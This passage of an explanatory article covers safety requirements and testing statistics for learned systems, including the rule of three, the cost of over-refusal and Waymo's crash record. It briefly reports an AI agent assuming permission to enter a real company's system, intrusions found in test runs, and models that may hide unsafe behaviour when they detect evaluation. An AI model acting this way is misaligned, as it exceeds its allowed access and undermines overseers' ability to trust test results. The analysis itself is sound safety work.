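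### Tolerable violations and how a system degrades

Even a well-designed system will sometimes break a requirement, and engineers should decide in advance what happens then. Designers of fault-tolerant computers already write "failure semantics", which state how a computer degrades when a part fails. Zhu and Janapa Reddi want similar "safety semantics" for chips that run learned models. These would state how a chip degrades and also which violations are tolerable and which are not.

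They don't give an example, but for a self-driving shuttle the semantics might look like this:

| Event | Tolerable? | What the shuttle does |
|---|---|---|
| The camera loses a pedestrian for one image | Yes | Continues to track the person from earlier images |
| The model's answer arrives a fifth of a second late | Yes, if this happens rarely | Slows down until answers arrive on time |
| The radar stops working | Only until the next safe stopping place | Drives there at walking pace and waits |
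| Both sensors lose a pedestrian who was in its path | No | Brakes at once |

If chip designers compress a model to save power and it loses three percentage points of accuracy, such a table helps them find out whether the extra errors are confined to single images or make the system lose track of pedestrians. The accuracy score alone doesn't show this. The table would also have exposed the tracking problem in Tempe, because software that discards a person's earlier positions violates the requirement in the first row.

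Zhu and Janapa Reddi also propose leaving the average case to machine learning and the worst case to control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to keep aircraft and other machines stable. For example, a learned model could choose the shuttle's speed while a simple controller makes sure the shuttle can always stop within its sensors' range. Engineers could analyse the controller thoroughly without understanding the model. The controller relies on the sensors, though, so it wouldn't help if they failed to detect an obstacle.

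### Guidance as it stands in 2026

AMLAS is guidance rather than a standard. It has six stages, from the requirements for the whole system to testing the model in the finished product, and these lead to 34 pieces of evidence. Developers combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

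Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it suits a pedestrian detector better than an AI agent. It also takes the system's safety requirements as given, so if the people who wrote them overlooked a hazard, even a perfect AMLAS safety case will omit it unless developers find it at a later stage and go back.

For cars, the main document on AI is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It covers dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by its AI components, through inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. The goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", so a car can meet it and still make errors. Developers build an argument that the car meets this goal, as in AMLAS. According to BSI, the British standards body, the framework covers deriving safety requirements,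 data, design and the evidence for the final argument. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes a section on metrics and thresholds.

The specification complements ISO 21448, which covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. It focuses mainly on machine learning but doesn't cover any particular method, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so car makers still have to work out the numbers for their own models.

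ISO now lists the document as due for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a full international standard, ISO 8800. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. The new series covers dangerous vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors", so a narrow definition of "error" in Part 1 could leave out a car that does exactly what its makers specified and still hurts someone. A separate report on how to measure the safety of AI in cars is also at an early stage. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, an entry in the German standards body's list of projects, gives a start date of June 2026.

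Other industries rely on work by ISO and the IEC on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment such as an emergency stop working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report, describes the risks and available methods. A three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further and set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the first part, distinguishes three situations:

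- AI is part of a safety function, such as a camera that stops a machine when a hand comes near.
- A safety function without AI protects people from a system that uses AI, such as a fixed speed limiter on a robot with learned movements.
- Developers use AI to design or test a safety function, such as a language model that writes the code for a brake controller.

Requirements for the model are strictest in the first situation, because failing to detect a hand can directly cause an injury. In the second, engineers can require less of the model and more of the limiter. In the third, the finished machine might never run the model but could still make the same mistakes.

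ISO's catalogue still lists all three parts of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* as drafts. The comment period for Part 3, the last part, closed on 11 April 2026. For now, manufacturers outside the car industry have a published description of the problem but no finished requirements from this project.

### Systems with no fixed use

All these methods assume that engineers know where people will use the system. SMIRK's developers could limit it to rural roads. A general-purpose language model may help one person with homework and another with a drug dose, and its developer can't list every use in advance.

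Khlaaf argues that the sheer number of uses makes the risks of such models intractable to assess as long as nobody defines an operating domain. She thinks it would be unproductive to assume that developers must first solve the problem of evaluating a model for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, not vehicles of every kind. She proposes defining an operating domain for each intended use of a model and assessing the risks separately for each. Her scheme has five headings:

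- the application, such as law or healthcare
- the people involved, including users, people whom the model judges and workers who label its data
- the part of the system through which harm could occur, such as the training data or the user interface
- legally protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
- assets, including data, money and equipment

Assessors ask what could go wrong in each combination. One recorded hazard is that workers who label hateful material about their own gender identity may suffer lasting distress. Someone who looked only at the model's answers would miss this hazard.

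However, the scheme lists 17 areas of application and eight groups of people, which gives 136 combinations before the assessors consider the other three headings. They will have to decide which combinations deserve attention, and that again depends on judgement about likely harms.

Once the use of a model is fixed, it is possible to calculate how often the model may fail. Suppose that one in 2,000 conversations with the clinic's chatbot for patients involves symptoms of an emergency, and that without a warning, one in 10 of these patients would wait too long before calling an ambulance. If the clinic will tolerate one such delay in 10 million conversations, the chatbot may fail to give the warning in at most 1 emergency in 500. On a telephone line for people with sudden symptoms, where one conversation in 10 might be an emergency, the same calculation gives a limit of 1 in 100,000. A model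 could therefore be safe enough for the clinic but far too dangerous for the telephone line, and its original developer may not know which way a customer is using it.

Operating domains are also harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a car. A shuttle can detect rain and stay parked, but a conversation about diet can turn into one about chest pain within a sentence. The chatbot has to detect that it has left its domain, which requires some of the medical knowledge that the domain was supposed to make unnecessary. Khlaaf's proposal therefore works better for a company that builds one product on a general model than for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything.

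A safety case for a general-purpose model has the same problem, because the AMLAS definition refers to a given application and environment. Developers can instead argue that the model lacks some dangerous ability, as Google DeepMind did for scheming. Such an argument covers many uses at once, but it still needs a precise statement of the harm, and reviewers found that DeepMind's safety case lacked one.

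Developers could also write requirements for AI agents that apply to every task. For example, they could require an agent to fail a task rather than exceed its limits, just as the car must miss its turn rather than force its way across. Testers can check this by giving the agent tasks it can't complete within its permissions and counting how often it stops. Anthropic's re-runs suggest that such a rule can work, since one of its models stopped reliably once the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty.

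The rule also needs precisely defined limits, or the agent will interpret them itself, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it assumed that it had permission to enter a real company's system. The agent also needs instructions for returning to a safe state, because giving up isn't always safe. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without half of them.

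### The cost of a definition that is too broad

If "harm" includes anything that might contribute to a bad outcome, a developer can reduce it by making the model refuse more often. But needless refusals can hurt people too. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets may need to know at once how many are dangerous. In the NOHARM study, a hypothetical adviser who always recommended doing nothing put more patients at risk than any of the models did.

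Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions about medicines, and 100 come from people who plan to hurt someone. These are the results of two invented rules for refusing:

| Rule | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the user seems to intend harm | 90 | 1,000 |
| Refuse any question about dangerous doses | 99 | 50,000 |

The broader rule stops nine more dangerous requests and turns away 49,000 more people with ordinary reasons for asking. Even if each of those nine refusals prevents an injury, the broader rule does more harm than good if one in 5,000 of those extra people comes to equal harm for lack of an answer. A developer who counts only dangerous answers will miss this, because that count leaves out the people refused. The requirements should therefore limit needless refusals, as SMIRK's requirements limit ghosts.

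A broad definition also takes more of engineers' time, because every further requirement needs its own data, tests and argument. Borg and colleagues produced a large safety case even for a simple braking system on simulated rural roads. Hawkins and colleagues therefore count security, usability or ease of explanation as safety requirements only where they affect how dangerous the model's output is. A confusing screen on a machine that sets drug doses could lead a nurse to enter ten times the right amount, so its design would be a safety requirement, whereas a confusing screen on a photo app would be a quality problem.

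## How much testing shows that a harmful failure is rare enough?

A requirement such as "miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 100,000" is much harder to check than an accuracy figure. A tester needs roughly 600 labelled examples to measure an accuracy of about 93% to within two percentage points. But a camera that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, ten times the limit, has a 94% chance of missing none of 600 pedestrians, so the tester probably couldn't tell it from a camera that meets the requirement.

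### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails harmfully in a fraction $p$ of its uses. The chance that $n$ independent trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance, so the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

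$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three: after $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

If one of $n$ trials fails, the testers look for the failure rate $p$ at which they would see at most one failure only 5% of the time. They solve $e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.05$, where $m = np$ is the expected number of failures, and get $m \approx 4.7$. If two trials fail, $m$ rises to about 6.3.

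| Limit to demonstrate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 3,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. A pass is therefore weak evidence if the developer repeated the test until the system passed. In 14 attempts, a system exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once.

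A system that meets the requirement can also fail this test. To have a 90% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure, a system can fail no more than about once in 2.8 million uses, which is 28 times less often than the requirement allows.

Testers can save a lot of work by concentrating on the dangerous cases. To show that the clinic's chatbot fails to give its warning in at most 1 emergency in 500, they need to test it on 1,500 emergencies and see no failures. If 1 conversation in 2,000 is an emergency, they would have to collect about 3 million ordinary conversations to find that many. They could instead write 1,500 emergencies themselves, provided these resemble the ones patients will describe.

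### When the rule does not apply

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. A minute of video at 10 images a second contains 600 images but perhaps only one pedestrian, and a detector that misses her in one image is likely to miss her in the next. Counting images instead of pedestrians would make the evidence look hundreds of times stronger than it is. Similarly, a thousand rewordings of one medical question are not a thousand independent trials.

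It also assumes that test conditions match conditions of use. Suppose a detector fails only in fog, where it misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If fog makes up 1% of the test, the overall miss rate is 1 in 100,000. In a region where fog makes up 10% of driving, the same detector misses 1 in 10,000.

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same. Retraining can make a model fail on inputs that it used to handle, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials restarts at zero after each update. Developers may have good reasons to think that the old evidence is still valid after a small update, but those reasons have to come from something other than the rule of three.

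Larger samples don't help if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because they show only how it behaves in tests. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since a model that recognises a test may take risks that it would avoid in real use. This may have happened in Anthropic's imitation of its cybersecurity tests.

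### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

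Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If they were 20% safer, 5 billion miles of driving would give a 50% chance of showing it, and 11 billion miles an 80% chance. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time of this estimate.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that estimates like these rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because about 100 people would die over that distance. The inaccuracy matters more for much safer cars. For cars 80% safer, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give about 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even a test with no deaths requires 275 million.

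Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulation, tests of specific scenarios, pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Ten years later, one company's cars have driven nearly 275 million miles without a human driver, but mostly in a taxi service, so much of the evidence came after release.

### Waymo's record

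That company is Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crash category | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
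| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers because, according to a government estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. An earlier version of the comparison appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

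Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals on its charts, and we can approximate them from the differences it publishes. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of about 95%. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, about 183 against 1,024, it is 79% to 85%. These ranges don't allow for errors in the benchmark or for missing data. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time, and if three such cases turned out to be serious, the 95% reduction would fall to 90%.

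In three cities Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or death, which it reports as a 100% reduction. The rule of three shows how different these three clean records are:

| City | Million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Highest rate not ruled out, compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.3 times |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 times |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 times |

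Human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record over the same distance in Atlanta, so that record is weak evidence by itself.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison. An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, supports this caution. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which amounts to only 1.1 over that distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could still have been as high as 2.7 times the human rate.

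The totals also combine many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the data and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Combining versions is reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but it doesn't show that the latest version is safe. Waymo relies on a separate safety case for that.

### Which crashes count

Until June 2025, American rules required companies to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while human drivers often don't report crashes, even when someone is injured. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", and counted "maybe" as "yes" to be cautious.

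Their data show how much this choice matters. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The same 50 million Waymo miles give three very different comparisons:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

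The top row is plainly unfair to Waymo, because the company had to report even scratches, while the human figure includes only crashes that people chose to report. Teoh and colleagues prefer the middle row and give a 95% interval equivalent to a reduction of 60% to 75%. They could draw no conclusion for some kinds of crash. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

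The human crash rate used for comparison also varies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing crashes by miles isn't enough, because the result still depends on the benchmark, the location and the driving conditions. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. In Phoenix the figures are 1.95 and 1.33, a gap about the size of Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. The much larger gap in San Francisco probably reflects the extra weight Waymo gives to dense streets, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area for the IIHS figure. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on both benchmarks, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than the intervals suggest.

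A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that all American driverless cars together had 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect safer driving, but in June 2025 the government stopped requiring reports of the most minor damage, which would have lowered the rate even if the cars had driven no better.

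Even a concrete criterion for severity, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If any tow makes a crash "severe", reversing accidents appear to be 10 times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing accidents remained.

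A crash is also less likely to injure someone if the car is empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang, who included other companies' cars, calculates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars injure someone. Waymo points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag opens have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the improvement. Having no one in the car does prevent injuries, so it belongs in an estimate of harm, but it isn't evidence of how well the software drives.

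Teoh and colleagues add that outperforming the average human driver doesn't make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They could study only Waymo's crash rate because other companies don't publish enough mileage data. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of these services.

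### Near misses and other stand-ins

Testers can get more evidence from fewer miles by counting an event more common than the harm itself. After RAND's report, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He estimated in a mailing-list message, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), that a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would also have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

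The reasoning works for near misses too:

$$\text{harm rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times \text{share of near misses that end in harm}$$

Suppose the tolerable rate is one injury in 10 million miles, and one near miss in 1,000 ends in an injury. The car may then have at most one near miss in 10,000 miles, which testers can demonstrate with 30,000 miles without a near miss instead of 30 million miles without an injury.

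The saving depends entirely on the figure of one in 1,000, which may differ for a new kind of driver. Among human drivers, Waymo's benchmarks imply that about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. Applying this share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about 10 serious ones, but there were about three. Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes overstated the danger here, though it would understate the danger of a car that crashes rarely but at full speed.

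*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a principle from clinical trials, that a stand-in measure supports a claim about the real harm only if it predicts that harm in the population concerned. Hard braking, for instance, is an obvious sign of a near miss, but a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't brake for her. The limits Uber placed on sudden braking before the Tempe crash would have improved a score based on hard braking while making the car more dangerous.

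Simulation has a similar weakness. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. People had caused all of these crashes, so the simulation couldn't reveal new kinds of accident that only a machine would cause.

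Near misses are most useful for finding particular hazards. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. If a car passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, no crash is recorded. But engineers can learn what to fix from even a few such events, long before anyone could estimate how often a child would be hit.

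### Severe tests and the failures they find

*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard for when passing a test counts as evidence. A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have failed the test if it were false. For example, 300 clean trials severely test the claim that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, because a worse system would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the trials. The same trials barely test the claim that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses, because a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would still pass 97% of the time. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the same standard to check whether algorithms predict what their makers intend.

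Navaie argues that researchers judging AI safety claims learn less from a score of 99.9% than from the 0.1% of cases that failed. Someone has to read those failures, grade their severity and find out what they have in common.

A single failure can also be much stronger evidence than a long clean run. Suppose the limit is one failure in 100,000 trials and testers run 1,000. A system at the limit has a 99% chance of a clean run, and one that fails ten times as often has a 90% chance, so a clean run barely helps to distinguish them. But exactly one failure is about nine times as likely from the worse system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the general point that, below a calculable harm rate, one reproduced failure outweighs a clean benchmark.

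Testers can make tests more severe by looking for inputs that cause failures, such as messages from patients who describe chest pain in slang or play it down. But these tests don't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the testers chose the inputs. They need random samples to estimate that rate.

Judging a system by the failures found could also reward developers who hardly look. Anthropic found three of its intrusions by searching its old test runs, and a company that had not searched would have had none of these to report. Developers should therefore publish how hard they looked as well as what they found, and outsiders should repeat the search. Such independent checks seem to be rare. In a pilot study of 10 papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, and the rule of three gives an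 upper limit of about 30% for the share of papers that cite such a check, close to the 28% Navaie calculates by another method.

The range of possible inputs to a general-purpose model is practically unlimited, so Navaie doesn't claim that severe testing can certify one as safe. Even aviation doesn't rely on testing alone. Its target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take 3 billion hours without one, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop. Engineers instead argue that the design is safe, based on redundant parts and knowledge of how each part fails. Developers of learned systems have much less of that knowledge.

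Design can still reduce the amount of testing needed. In the braking example, adding a radar raised the camera's allowed failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. That would cut the number of failure-free trials the camera needs from 300,000 to 30,000, though the radar would also need testing.
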